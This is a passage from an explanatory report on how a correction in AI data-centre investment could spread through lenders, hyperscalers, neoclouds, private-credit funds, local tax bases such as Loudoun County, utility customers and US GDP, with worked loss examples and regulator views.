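| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak revenue at an AI lab | Companies that rent computing to the lab | OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from September to November 2026 |
| A failed refinancing | Developers and neoclouds with loans falling due | Blue Owl, Ares, Apollo, Blackstone and KKR limited withdrawals from private-credit funds |
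| Higher interest rates | Borrowers with floating rates and holders of long bonds | France's ten-year yield passed 5% in October 2026, for the first time since 2002 |
| A jump in efficiency | Chip makers and labs | Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day after DeepSeek released R1 |
| A fall in share prices | Investors who borrowed to buy shares | Situational Awareness shrank from about $45 billion to $10 billion in July 2026 |

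Higher interest rates can do damage even without bad news about AI. A 20-year bond that pays $6 a year on $100 is worth only about $89 once investors can get 7% elsewhere. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* (May 2026) explains that such losses can make lenders cut back on credit when indebted companies need to refinance. According to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, an IMF article by Vamvakidis and Wu (2026), higher rates also lower share prices because investors value future profits less. At a discount rate of 8%, $100 of profit in ten years is worth $46 today, but at 9% it is worth $42.

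The ECB thinks that difficulty raising money or competition from cheaper AI models could undermine the profit forecasts behind current share prices, according to The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026). The effect of cheaper models is harder to judge. So far they have brought in more customers, so demand for computing might well recover after another jump in efficiency. But if a developer has a loan due in three months, its lenders may refuse to renew it before anyone knows how customers will respond.

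### One possible sequence

If a large AI lab's revenue stalled for most of 2027 and its investors stopped covering its losses, new projects would probably stop first, because cancelling one before construction starts costs little. Analysts expect the five largest spenders to spend $1.08 trillion in 2027. If they cut that by a third, their suppliers would lose $360 billion of orders, including about $230 billion for chips and other computing hardware. Chip makers' sales could therefore fall before any tenant missed a payment.

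Rents would fall next, because the lab would let its short contracts lapse and try to sublet capacity it didn't need, while buildings that developers had started in 2025 and 2026 kept opening. Owners of B200s could survive if rents halved, but owners of the more expensive Vera Rubin chips could withstand only a smaller fall. Competition could also push rents far below break-even, as it did with idle fibre after 2000.

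Eventually a tenant would be unable to pay, perhaps a neocloud that had signed a long lease and was now earning less from renting out its chips. The landlord would often agree to a lower rent, since some rent is better than none. If the tenant went bankrupt instead, US law would let it give up the lease and would limit the landlord's claim for future rent to one to three years' worth, depending on the time left on the lease. On Anthropic's $19 billion of leases in Kentucky, that claim would be at most about $2.9 billion. The landlord would also have to share the tenant's remaining assets with other creditors. This is one reason lenders wanted Google's backing for those leases.

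Lenders would then turn to the guarantors. A company like Google might take over the lease and use the building itself, which would reduce its loss. But it would need to build less elsewhere, so developers and chip makers would lose more orders. Nvidia has less use for several gigawatts of data centres, so it would be more likely to pay in cash or look for new tenants while its own sales were falling.

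Finally, lenders would tighten their terms for all data-centre developers. Suppose they had been lending $80 towards every $100 of construction and now lent only $60. A developer with $2 billion of its own money could previously build a $10 billion campus, but could now afford only a $5 billion one. Construction by such developers would halve even if interest rates stayed the same. A developer whose construction loan fell due then might fail even though its tenant was paying on time. Its failure would leave another data centre for sale, which would lower the value of the rest.

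If a correction began with a failed refinancing, it would affect this last stage first and the labs later, when their suppliers could no longer borrow to build for them.

### The losses on one campus

Suppose a campus costs $10 billion, funded by $2 billion from its owners, $2 billion of junior debt and $6 billion of senior debt. Senior lenders have first claim on the campus. Junior lenders get paid only after them, so they charge higher interest. The tenant then fails, and the campus sells for $5 billion. The table shows who bears the loss without a guarantee, and who bears it if a richer company has guaranteed that the campus will be worth at least $8 billion.

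| | Money put in | Loss without a guarantee | Loss with an $8 billion guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owners | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Junior lenders | $2 billion | $2 billion | none |
| Senior lenders | $6 billion | $1 billion | none |
| Guarantor | none | none | $3 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The guarantee protects both groups of lenders, but the total loss is still $5 billion. If the guarantor could pay only half of what it owed, the lenders would have $6.5 billion to share. The senior lenders would still be repaid in full, but the junior lenders would lose $1.5 billion.

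Senior lenders' losses rise quickly once the cushion beneath them is gone. If the owners had to sell the campus quickly for $4 billion instead of $5 billion, the senior lenders' loss without a guarantee would double to $2 billion. The lenders might therefore do better to keep the campus running and wait for a buyer, but only if they don't need the cash.

A lender's own borrowing also magnifies its investors' losses. A fund might hold $100 of loans, bought with $50 from investors and $50 of borrowed money, including $5 of this campus's junior debt. When that debt becomes worthless, the fund loses 5% of its assets, but its investors lose 10% of their money.

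### Which companies could absorb the losses

The table ranks the exposed companies from most to least able to absorb losses. Oracle appears separately from the other hyperscalers because its finances are much weaker.

| Companies | Main protection | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | Large income from other businesses, and room to cut spending | Leases and purchases they have already agreed to |
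| Chip makers | High profits, and payment around delivery | Sales could fall while guarantees fell due |
| Oracle | An established database business | Heavy debt and reliance on OpenAI |
| AI labs | Cash from investors | Fixed computing bills |
| Developers | Buildings and power connections, often with a guaranteed lease | Construction loans and little income of their own |
| Neoclouds | Contracts with customers | Debt backed by chips that lose value quickly |

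The four strongest companies could write off a lot of hardware. In April the IMF (2026) published a stylised scenario analysis of how obsolescence could affect hyperscalers' balance sheets. Figures from earlier sections allow a rough version. The five largest spenders plan to invest about $820 billion in 2026. If 65% goes on computing hardware and that hardware loses half its value, they would lose about $270 billion. That is around 30% of the cash their operations would have to generate in 2027 on Invesco's forecast. The loss would hurt shareholders badly, but a write-off wouldn't directly reduce the cash available to pay lenders.

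They could also cut back. If Amazon had halved its spending on property and equipment in the year to September 2026, its free cash flow would have been about $63 billion instead of negative $42 billion.

The ranking of chip makers is less certain, because Nvidia's guarantee in Ohio alone could cost it up to $105 billion.

Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI. At the break-even cost calculated from Foxconn's figures, OpenAI would pay Oracle about $64 billion a year for the 6 gigawatts it has agreed to rent. If OpenAI could pay only half of that, Oracle would be short $32 billion a year, about a quarter of its total debt. Most of that capacity is unfinished, so Oracle could delay or cancel some of it.

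Anthropic might outlast Oracle in a short crisis, because it had access to more than $220 billion of cash and credit after its stock-market listing. But Anthropic has no older business to rely on if demand for AI stays weak for years. OpenAI is in a worse position because it expects to use up another $40 billion of cash in 2027.

Developers rank above neoclouds because they usually own something that will keep much of its value, such as a building with a power connection. A neocloud may owe rent on the building as well as payments on the chips inside it. However, a developer without a tenant is weaker than a neocloud with several years of firm contracts.

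### Who holds the debt

Losses on data-centre debt would reach many kinds of investor. The table covers the main groups.

| Holder | What it has at risk | What could force it to sell or stop lending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large US banks | Close to $1 trillion of exposure across the industry | Losses on loans, or trouble at the funds they lend to |
| Life insurers | Long-term bonds and some riskier private debt | Downgrades that require them to hold more capital |
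| Bond funds | Hyperscalers' bonds and high-yield developer debt | Investors withdrawing money |
| Business development companies | Riskier private loans | Withdrawals, and limits on their own borrowing |
| Pension funds | Shares, bonds and stakes in private-credit funds | A need for cash while some investments are locked up |

The banks' figure covers very different risks. EconoTimes reports that the Fed's count includes special purpose vehicles and private-credit funds as well as large technology firms, developers and utilities. A loan to Microsoft or a regulated utility is much safer than one backed by a neocloud's chips. A 10% loss on the whole trillion dollars would be $100 billion. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements after about $550 billion of hypothetical losses. AI losses could come on top of others in a recession, but they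 look too small to threaten the largest banks by themselves.

The ECB thinks that euro-area banks are not materially exposed to a correction in AI assets, but that they could suffer through their links to funds and other non-banks. Colliander writes that banks lend to investment funds and increasingly rely on non-banks for their own funding. A fund under pressure might therefore default on a bank loan or withdraw money it had placed with a bank.

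Business development companies (BDCs), US investment companies that lend mainly to small and medium-sized businesses, are already under some pressure. Many sell shares to the public. 樊志菁, summarising the Fed's report, writes that BDC prices have fallen, that investors are taking out more than they put in, and that funds are still limiting withdrawals. A common limit is 5% of the fund per quarter, so if investors ask for 15%, each gets only a third of the amount requested. The limit keeps the fund from having to sell its loans cheaply, but investors who need cash may sell other assets instead, which can spread losses to markets unrelated to data centres.

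AI can hurt private credit funds whether it succeeds or disappoints. According to the Fed's spring survey, part of the pressure on private credit came from worries that AI would damage some of the funds' borrowers. If AI disappointed, those borrowers might recover, but loans to data centres would lose value. A fund with both kinds of loan is therefore partly protected, though it could lose on both if lenders became cautious before the borrowers recovered.

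Life insurers are less likely to face a rush of withdrawals because many of their policies last for decades. They can hold a long bond through a bad year if they still expect repayment. But 樊志菁 writes that their own debts are high by historical standards, so they are less able to absorb losses than they once were.

European investors hold some of this debt too. Hyperscalers account for almost 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years left to run, Colliander reports. Non-banks in the euro area hold 16% to 26% of their share portfolios in American technology and AI companies. In Sweden, funds in the state pension system's individual accounts own 228 billion kronor of AI shares, or a little over $20 billion. A pension fund could therefore lose on its shares and bonds at the same time, even though it bought the bonds partly to offset losses on shares.

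### What central banks and the IMF expect

The ECB, the Bank of England, the Fed and the IMF agree on much of how a correction would spread, but say less about how likely one is.

The ECB assumes that AI companies' share prices depend on very high profit expectations. In its November review, it warned that "a shift in the AI narrative could trigger an abrupt market repricing", according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). The review includes a box by Puga (2026), *The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*. In the past, losses would have fallen mainly on shareholders, but with the move to borrowing they could now reach bondholders too. Colliander reports that hyperscalers' credit spreads have widened relative to those of other companies with the same ratings, especially on long bonds. The ECB thinks this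 may mean investors find the ratings too generous. If so, some insurers and bond funds hold riskier debt than they assume under their own rules.

The ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said in a speech on 16 November that AI companies may be competing with governments for money, according to *ECB varnar* (Colliander, 2026). The ECB expects the large US technology companies to invest $5.5 trillion by 2030, so this competition could last for years. Vujčić's main concern was that problems with AI, government debt and investment funds could occur at the same time. A fund that lost money on AI might sell government bonds to raise cash, which would push up interest rates for everyone.

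The Bank of England also expects separate problems to become more closely linked, but some of its evidence is reassuring. Investors' expectations for AI companies' earnings swung repeatedly in the second half of 2026, and existing weaknesses amplified some market moves, but few of these moves spread from one market to another. For example, hedge funds cutting their debts helped to push up French government bond yields, with little effect on British government bonds. This is some evidence that a sharp fall needn't spread everywhere. It is less relevant to private loans to data centres, which investors can't sell nearly as easily.

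Michael Barr of the Fed is more concerned that complex financing makes it "hard to know where risk resides", according to *Fed's first close look at AI buildout finds $3 trillion of commitments* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (Barr, 2026) discusses the $3 trillion of commitments outside large technology companies' recorded debt. Suppose one of ten similar funds has lost $1 billion on a failed campus. Investors who know which fund it is will withdraw from that one, but if they don't know, they may withdraw from all ten, and the nine sound funds will have to limit withdrawals or sell loans.

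The Fed's survey is weaker evidence than it first appears. The 87% who named AI as a risk were 20 of 23 contacts, up from 10 of 20 in the spring. According to the Fed's spring report, the survey asks which shocks would do the most harm *if* they happened, so the answers are not forecasts. The contacts also had different dangers in mind. Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) mentions cyberattacks, complex financing and a slowdown in AI earnings that could bring down the wider stock market. The survey does show that concern about AI spread quickly among people in finance.

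The IMF has become more worried during 2026. In April it thought the war in the Middle East might slow AI investment. It expected such a slowdown to have only a modest effect on financial stability, although companies that relied on circular financing could suffer. By October it listed an AI-driven market correction among its three main risks. Vamvakidis and Wu describe a scenario in which disappointing AI profits lower the price of AI assets, and borrowing makes the fall worse.

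An IMF review examined 14 circular deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue. That is almost $1.50 of promised spending for every dollar of financing, and the difference has to come from customers or new investors. If a key company in these deals got into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue and their shares in it would lose value. Lenders would doubt whether debt that depended on both would be repaid.

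The IMF expects a correction to threaten the financial system only if existing weaknesses amplify the initial losses enough to disrupt lending, according to 耿 and 刘 (2026) in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*. The Fed may soon have more detailed estimates. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that staff had begun to model scenarios ranging from an AI growth boom to an AI disappointment.

### Slow deflation or a sudden stop

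In a slow deflation, hyperscalers would hold their spending flat or reduce it over two or three years. Rents would drift down, and lenders would renew most loans at higher interest rates or extend them. Some developers and neoclouds would fail, but one at a time, so buyers would have time to inspect the failed companies' data centres and arrange financing. The total loss could still be large. Shareholders would bear more of it than lenders, because loans shrink as borrowers repay them.

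In a sudden stop, lenders would refuse almost all new loans for several weeks or months. Developers would run out of money with buildings half finished, and owners would have to sell when few buyers could borrow. Sound projects would fail alongside bad ones, because even a developer with a paying tenant might be unable to replace a loan that was due that month.

The largest companies could survive a sudden halt in lending fairly easily. If they couldn't borrow at all in 2027, they could close the $200 billion cash shortfall that Invesco expects by cutting their planned spending by about 19%. In practice this would be harder, because Oracle can't use Microsoft's surplus cash and contracts may require companies to buy chips they no longer want. Even so, they would have to slow their spending long before they had to default.

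Their strength also makes a slow deflation more likely. Their long bonds give them time, and they could buy or lease capacity from failed developers. If Google took over a lease that Anthropic couldn't pay for, the lenders might never record a loss.

Situational Awareness's losses in July support this view. The fund nearly collapsed and shrank by more than three-quarters, yet the ECB reported in November that bad loans at euro-area banks were at a record low of 2.2% in September. But most of the fund's bets were in markets where it could sell quickly. Nobody yet knows what would happen if several lenders tried to sell unfinished data centres at once.

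The hyperscalers' strong balance sheets may not contain the damage, for two reasons. First, hyperscalers protect themselves by cutting spending, which takes revenue away from chip makers, builders and developers. These suppliers could go through a deep recession even if the hyperscalers' bondholders were entirely safe. Second, the hyperscalers' strength helps only the borrowers they have promised to support. It does not protect, for example, the lenders behind the unsupported part of Anthropic's chip loan.

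Investor withdrawals are more likely than hyperscaler defaults to cause a sudden stop. Banks entered this period in good health, but EconoTimes' *ECB says AI valuations and debt risks threaten financial stability* (2026) reports that protections against system-wide risks are less developed for non-banks. 樊志菁 writes that hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and that a small number of funds account for much of it. On the evidence so far, a slow deflation looks more likely than a sudden stop, with heavy losses for shareholders and junior lenders. A sudden stop becomes more plausible if AI disappoints while interest rates are rising and investors are already trying to leave private-credit funds.

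### Would governments step in?

The debate over government support began well before any large AI company was in trouble. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a federal guarantee could make it cheaper to finance chips. She soon said that OpenAI was not seeking one, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, responded: "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He argued that other American labs would replace any that failed.

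In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and related equipment. Such a credit would help companies build more in good times and bad, whereas a bailout pays for losses after they occur. Critics worry that the credit would make a bailout more likely, because a government that has encouraged companies to build will find it harder to let them fail.

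Supporters of a rescue could argue that the United States needs its AI labs to compete with China, and that the failure of one large company might bring down many others. The first argument is a weak reason to protect investors, because a data centre can keep running after its owner goes bankrupt, as WorldCom's network did, and another lab can hire the staff. The government could also pay to keep a company running without saving its shareholders, as it did with General Motors in 2009. The old shareholders lost almost everything, and taxpayers lost roughly $11 billion of the $50 billion they put in.

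The risk of wider failures is a better reason for support, but it favours helping credit markets rather than a particular lab. Since the 2008 crisis, the law has allowed the Fed to lend in an emergency only through a programme open to many borrowers, with the Treasury's approval, and not to insolvent companies. In March 2020 the Fed announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and credit spreads began to narrow before it had bought any. It eventually bought only about $14 billion. A similar promise could help a sound developer renew its loan in a panic, but it wouldn't create demand for unneeded data centres.

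Expecting a government rescue can make a correction worse. Suppose a lender thinks there is a 20% chance that a borrower will default and that it would then lose half of a $100 loan. Its expected loss is $10. If it thinks the government would repay it in full in half of such defaults, the expected loss falls to $5, so it will charge less interest and lend to weaker projects. More data centres then get built, and taxpayers carry part of the risk without receiving any of the interest.

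Governments also have less room to help than they did in 2020. The IMF says economic policy has limited scope to provide support, and the Bank of England warns that rising public debt reduces governments' capacity to respond to shocks. Cutting interest rates to help AI borrowers would also be harder to justify while inflation is high.

That strengthens the case for acting before a correction. The IMF recommends limits on borrowing in AI and private credit, and on funds that promise investors quick withdrawals but lend their money for years. The ECB wants funds' withdrawal terms to match how quickly they can sell their assets, and is considering limits on hedge funds' borrowing. These measures would make a sudden stop less likely but would also make it harder for some developers to borrow now. Vujčić acknowledged that the tools for dealing with system-wide risks outside banks are still limited.

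## What a correction would mean for regions, electricity customers and the economy

A correction could hurt even people with no money in AI, through local taxes, construction jobs and electricity bills. It would hit hardest in counties that get much of their revenue from data centres, and in areas where a utility has built power lines for a customer that then leaves. A large fall in share prices would probably damage the national economy more than a halt in construction, because companies import much of the equipment they would stop buying.

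### Loudoun County's reliance on new computers

Loudoun County in northern Virginia expects about $1.3 billion in tax revenue from data centres this year (Sowers, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*, 2026). That is almost 40% of the county's tax revenue according to Marketplace (*"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end*, 2026), or 45% of local taxes according to a local civic group (Loudoun Coalition, *FY 2027 Budget*, 2026). In fiscal 2023 the share was 31%. The county has used the money to build 32 schools and cut its real-estate tax rate by 48 cents per $100 of property value over 13 years (SWVA Today, *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*).

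Bisnow reports that most of this revenue comes from the computers, not the buildings. The county values computers at a share of their original cost that falls every year, and charges $4.15 per $100 of that value. The tax consultancy DMA lists the shares that apply from 2026.

| Age of the computers | Share of original cost that the county taxes | Tax per $100 of original cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
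| First year | 60% | $2.49 |
| Second | 45% | $1.87 |
| Third | 30% | $1.25 |
| Fourth | 15% | $0.62 |
| Fifth | 10% | $0.42 |
| Sixth and later | 5% | $0.21 |

Suppose operators normally replace a fifth of their computers each year. If they stopped buying new ones and kept the old ones running, the county's equipment tax revenue would be 34% lower in the first year, 59% lower in the second and 75% lower in the third, even if every data centre stayed open. If equipment provides two-thirds of the $1.3 billion, the first-year loss would be about $300 million.

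Loudoun has already had a small shortfall of this kind. Its data-centre property tax revenue for the 2021 tax year fell $60 million short of the forecast, a gap of more than 10%, because operators installed equipment more slowly than the county had expected, according to Data Center Dynamics.

In 2023 the county created a reserve for such shortfalls, with a target of 10% of its yearly data-centre revenue. The reserve held $80 million by fiscal 2025, and a proposed payment of $47.7 million would bring it to the target the next year, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. The resulting total of about $130 million would cover less than half of the $300 million loss. Even if operators only halved their purchases, the county would lose about $150 million in the first year, slightly more than the reserve would hold.

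Loudoun would have to raise its property tax rate of 80.5 cents by about 17 cents to replace $300 million, since each cent brought in $17.3 million in fiscal 2026. That would add about $1,350 to an average homeowner's yearly bill of $6,280. A retired teacher who lives there told Marketplace that she would willingly pay up to $1,500 more a year to stop the data centres. If operators stopped buying computers, homeowners might have to pay nearly that much even though the buildings would remain.

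The county has other ways to absorb a loss. It ended fiscal 2025 with a $194 million surplus, largely because equipment tax revenue exceeded the forecast, and its rules limit such money to one-time needs, as Clifton explains in *BOS assigns $194M FY25 budget surplus to one-time priorities*. It also plans to spend $1.25 billion of local taxes on construction over six years, up from $903 million in an earlier plan. Supervisors could postpone some of those roads and buildings before cutting teachers' pay. Loudoun Coalition thinks the supervisors already recognise that the build-out will end.

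Taxes on land and buildings are steadier. They provided $221.8 million of the $465.9 million in tax that data centres paid to neighbouring Prince William County in 2025, according to the county's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). But the county values land and building shells by the rent they could earn, so lower rents or empty halls would eventually reduce this tax too. The value of data-centre property there rose 84% in a year, to $22.1 billion. The county attributes less than a third of the increase to growth, so most of it seems to have come from higher valuations, which could reverse.

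Virginia's state budget has also become more exposed to a correction, because the state's new tax on data centres' electricity will raise less if they use less power.

### Counties that are still waiting for the money

Stafford County, Virginia, has approved five data-centre campuses. The county's financial model projects net gains of tens of millions of dollars a year by the mid-2030s, but near-term revenue is uncertain and supervisors have raised concerns about incentives for Amazon, according to Potomac Local's *Stafford Supervisors Review Data Center Revenue Forecast* (2026).

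Stafford is already counting on data centres for $74.2 million of the $163.6 million by which it expects its general fund to grow over five years, according to FXBG Advance's *A First Look at Potential Fiscal Impact of Data Centers*. Schools alone need another $89.2 million. If the campuses never opened, the remaining growth would cover the schools but leave almost nothing for other services. Stafford would not have to cut services that data centres already pay for, as Loudoun might, but it has far less data-centre revenue to save for a bad year.

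Tax abatements make a host community more dependent on the industry's later years. On Loudoun's schedule, 64% of the tax due on a set of computers over its first six years falls in the first two. A county that waived the tax for those two years would therefore give up most of the revenue from the first set and would need the operator to buy a second set.

In July 2026 the developers of an unfinished campus in Saline Township, Michigan, asked for a local tax break worth $147 million. The township granted one about a ninth as large (Gardner, 2026, *Massive data center wins local tax break*). The smaller break protects more of the township's revenue if the campus succeeds, but the township can't tax buildings that are never completed.

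Louisa County, Virginia, cut its personal property tax rate by 15% while data centres there were still under construction. Supervisors chose this over a one-year rebate, Cville Right Now reports, so the lower rate stays until they vote to raise it. They had also saved about 60% of the cost of a new elementary school. In a downturn, the savings would help, but the lower tax rate would make the budget harder to balance.

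### Construction jobs

Construction of all kinds, including houses and roads, provided 11.5% of Loudoun's jobs in 2024, according to Loudoun Possible's *Loudoun's Evolution* (2026). That is about twice the national share. Across Virginia, JLARC's estimates imply that data-centre construction supports about 59,000 jobs, including those at suppliers and local businesses.

A building usually takes a year or two to finish, so steady construction work depends on developers starting new ones. Suppose a campus will have six buildings, the developer starts one every six months, and each needs an average of 1,000 workers for 18 months. With three buildings under way at a time, the site employs about 3,000 people. The project takes four years and leaves about 300 permanent jobs, based on JLARC's figure of 50 per building.

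If the developer started no new buildings but finished those under way, employment would fall from 3,000 to 2,000 within six months and to zero within 18. If its lenders stopped funding it, all the workers could leave within weeks. Most of the jobs would have ended anyway, but a halt would give the town less time to prepare.

Many of the workers on a large remote site come from elsewhere, so some of the unemployment would appear in their home towns, while the host town would lose their spending. Landlords who had bought houses to rent to electricians, and hotels that had added rooms, would be left with debts they had taken on expecting several more years of full occupancy. Public debts could last even longer. Port Washington in Wisconsin has some protection because it repays Vantage for local infrastructure out of the campus's property taxes. A town that had issued bonds for the same water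 and sewer lines would owe the money whether or not the campus opened.

### When a large electricity customer leaves

A utility must decide what to build years before it knows how much power a data centre will use. It forecasts demand, gets regulators' approval, and borrows to build lines and, in some states, power plants. It then recovers the cost through electricity rates over several decades. If the data centre closes or never opens, the debt remains. Regulators who consider the spending imprudent can make the utility's shareholders absorb it, but that is hard to justify for a project the regulators approved, so they usually spread the remaining cost over the other customers.

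The risk is large because requests for power far exceed likely demand. AEP Ohio, a utility that serves Columbus, had signed agreements to connect 4,000 megawatts of data centres by 2030, as much as central Ohio's entire peak demand in 2023. Developers had proposed another 30,000 megawatts, News From The States reports. Building for all these projects would have meant preparing for a peak load more than four times the existing one of roughly 9,400 megawatts.

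In July 2025 Ohio's utility regulator, PUCO (2025), ordered special terms for AEP Ohio's new data centres. They apply to new loads above 25 megawatts, while most existing data centres are exempt, as JD Supra's *Regulating the Surge* explains. The main protections are:

- **Minimum payments.** The customer pays for at least 85% of its contracted capacity even if it uses less. Before that, it has up to four years in which the minimum rises gradually.
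- **A long contract and an exit fee.** The contract lasts eight years after the build-up period. A customer that has completed eight years of a 12-year contract can leave at once by paying three years of charges, according to Data Center Frontier's *Ohio Sets New Precedent*.
- **Collateral.** A customer must put up more security unless it has a credit rating of at least A− or A3 and cash worth more than ten times the amount required, writes the law firm Vorys.

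After the terms took effect, the data-centre requests in AEP Ohio's queue fell from 30,000 megawatts to about 13,000. This suggests that more than half of the requested capacity came from developers unwilling or unable to commit to paying for it.

Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on equipment for one data centre and recovers it over 30 years with a 7% return. The data centre then owes about $81 million a year. If it leaves after eight years, $891 million of the equipment cost is still unpaid. An exit fee equal to three years at 85% of the normal charge brings in $206 million. The table shows the yearly cost if a million households have to cover the rest over the remaining 22 years.

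| What happens after the data centre leaves | Cost left for other customers | Per household, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It pays no exit fee and nobody takes its place | $891 million | $81 |
| It pays the exit fee and nobody takes its place | $686 million | $62 |
| It pays the fee and a new customer uses half the capacity | $240 million | $22 |

In practice businesses would pay part of this, so each household would pay less. But the exit fee covers less than a quarter of the unpaid cost. Even a data centre that stayed for all 12 years and then left would owe no exit fee and leave $811 million unpaid. The contract terms therefore help most against speculative requests and early failures. Over 30 years, the cost to households depends more on whether another customer wants the power.

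The Ohio terms mainly protect customers from the cost of wires, because AEP Ohio doesn't own the power plants. In Virginia, where Dominion builds both, regulators have approved 14-year contracts for new large customers from 2027. These customers must pay for wires based on at least 85% of their contracted demand, but for power plants based on at least 60%, so other customers carry more of the risk for plants than for wires.

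A bankrupt customer may be unable to pay the minimum charges or the exit fee, so collateral is especially important when the contract is with a special purpose vehicle that owns little besides the data centre. Ohio allows a financial sponsor to provide the collateral if it also signs the contract, according to Utility Dive. A large hyperscaler's signature would protect households much as Google's guarantees protect lenders.

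### How much growth depends on AI investment

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. Business investment in AI and consumer spending both contributed to the upward revision. But high investment can add much less to growth than it seems to.

GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a company spends $100 on a data centre and $50 of that goes on imported chips, the project adds only $50 to US GDP. Estimates that ignore imports therefore put AI's contribution to GDP far higher. The 2025 estimates in the table come from Gizmodo and Tom's Hardware, and the 2026 ones from Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) and Knightley, an economist at the bank ING.

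| Who estimated | Period | Imports subtracted? | Contribution to US growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Furman, Harvard | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Knightley | Year to the second quarter of 2026 | No | 50% |
| Federal Reserve economists | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points, or 35% |
| Joseph Politano, economic analyst | 2025 | Yes | 0.2 of 2.2 percentage points, or 9% |
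| Jan Hatzius, Goldman Sachs | 2025 | Yes | "basically zero" |

The studies also define AI investment differently. Furman and Knightley include ordinary software and information-processing equipment, much of which companies would have bought anyway. The Fed economists' estimate is the most useful for 2026, though it covers only one quarter. Net imports of computers and parts alone took 0.45 percentage points off growth in that quarter.

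AI investment would stop adding to growth if it stayed at its present level, but it would reduce GDP only if it fell. The one-third cut in the largest spenders' 2027 plans described earlier would remove $360 billion of orders. If two-thirds of the $230 billion of computing hardware in that total would have been imported, spending on US production would fall by a little over $200 billion, or about 0.6% of GDP. The true figure would be lower because some of the data centres are abroad. The fall would hurt builders and equipment makers, but it probably wouldn't cause a recession by itself. Chip-exporting economies such as Taiwan and South Korea would lose much of the rest of the orders.

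If a correction cut AI investment, other American companies might not invest enough to make up for it. In February 2026 the research firm Pantheon calculated that corporate investment in equipment would have been shrinking without AI (Edwards, 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*). AI may be causing some of that weakness, if data centres are raising the cost of electricity, electricians and credit for other companies. In that case, those companies could invest more after a correction, though probably not straight away.

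### Household wealth and spending

Rising share prices have encouraged Americans to spend more (Advisor Perspectives, 2025), and a fall would lead them to spend less. Gita Gopinath, formerly the IMF's second-in-command, estimated in The Economist in October 2025 that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion, about 70% of a year's GDP. It would cut growth in consumer spending by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by about two, before counting any fall in investment. Foreign investors could lose another $15 trillion.

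These figures imply that households would cut their yearly spending by three to four cents for each dollar they lost. The total is so large because Americans own far more shares, relative to the size of the economy, than they did in 2000. On Gopinath's estimate, the loss of spending would reduce GDP by about three times as much as the one-third cut in data-centre investment.

Gopinath was describing the effects of a very severe crash, not forecasting one. In January 2026 the IMF modelled a milder correction, with a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter credit, and estimated that it would reduce global growth by about 0.4 percentage points. The effect on spending is hard to predict because the richest tenth of households own most of the shares. They can lose a lot of money without having to cut back, but they also account for a large part of consumer spending.

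Pensioners and people close to retirement would have less time to recover their losses. Workers with no shares, even in towns that have never had a data centre, could still lose their jobs if richer households spent less on restaurants, travel and home improvements.

### Who would gain

Universities, start-ups and others that rent chips would benefit first, and a new AI lab could compete without raising billions of dollars up front. Buyers of phones and ordinary computers might also pay less, because AI servers would use fewer of the memory chips that are now in short supply.

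People who use AI models might not see lower prices, at least at first. If investors stopped covering OpenAI's losses, the company might have to charge more even as its computing costs fell. Customers of a profitable lab, or of a company that runs open-weight models on rented chips, would be more likely to benefit.

Electricity customers could gain in some places and lose in others. Forecast data-centre demand has pushed up auction prices on the PJM grid. If much of that demand disappeared, prices in later auctions should fall, which would benefit every customer on the grid. But prices from past auctions would still apply, and a household whose utility had built lines for a failed campus could pay more for wires even if its power cost less. Factories waiting for a connection would gain most clearly, since they could use lines others had requested.
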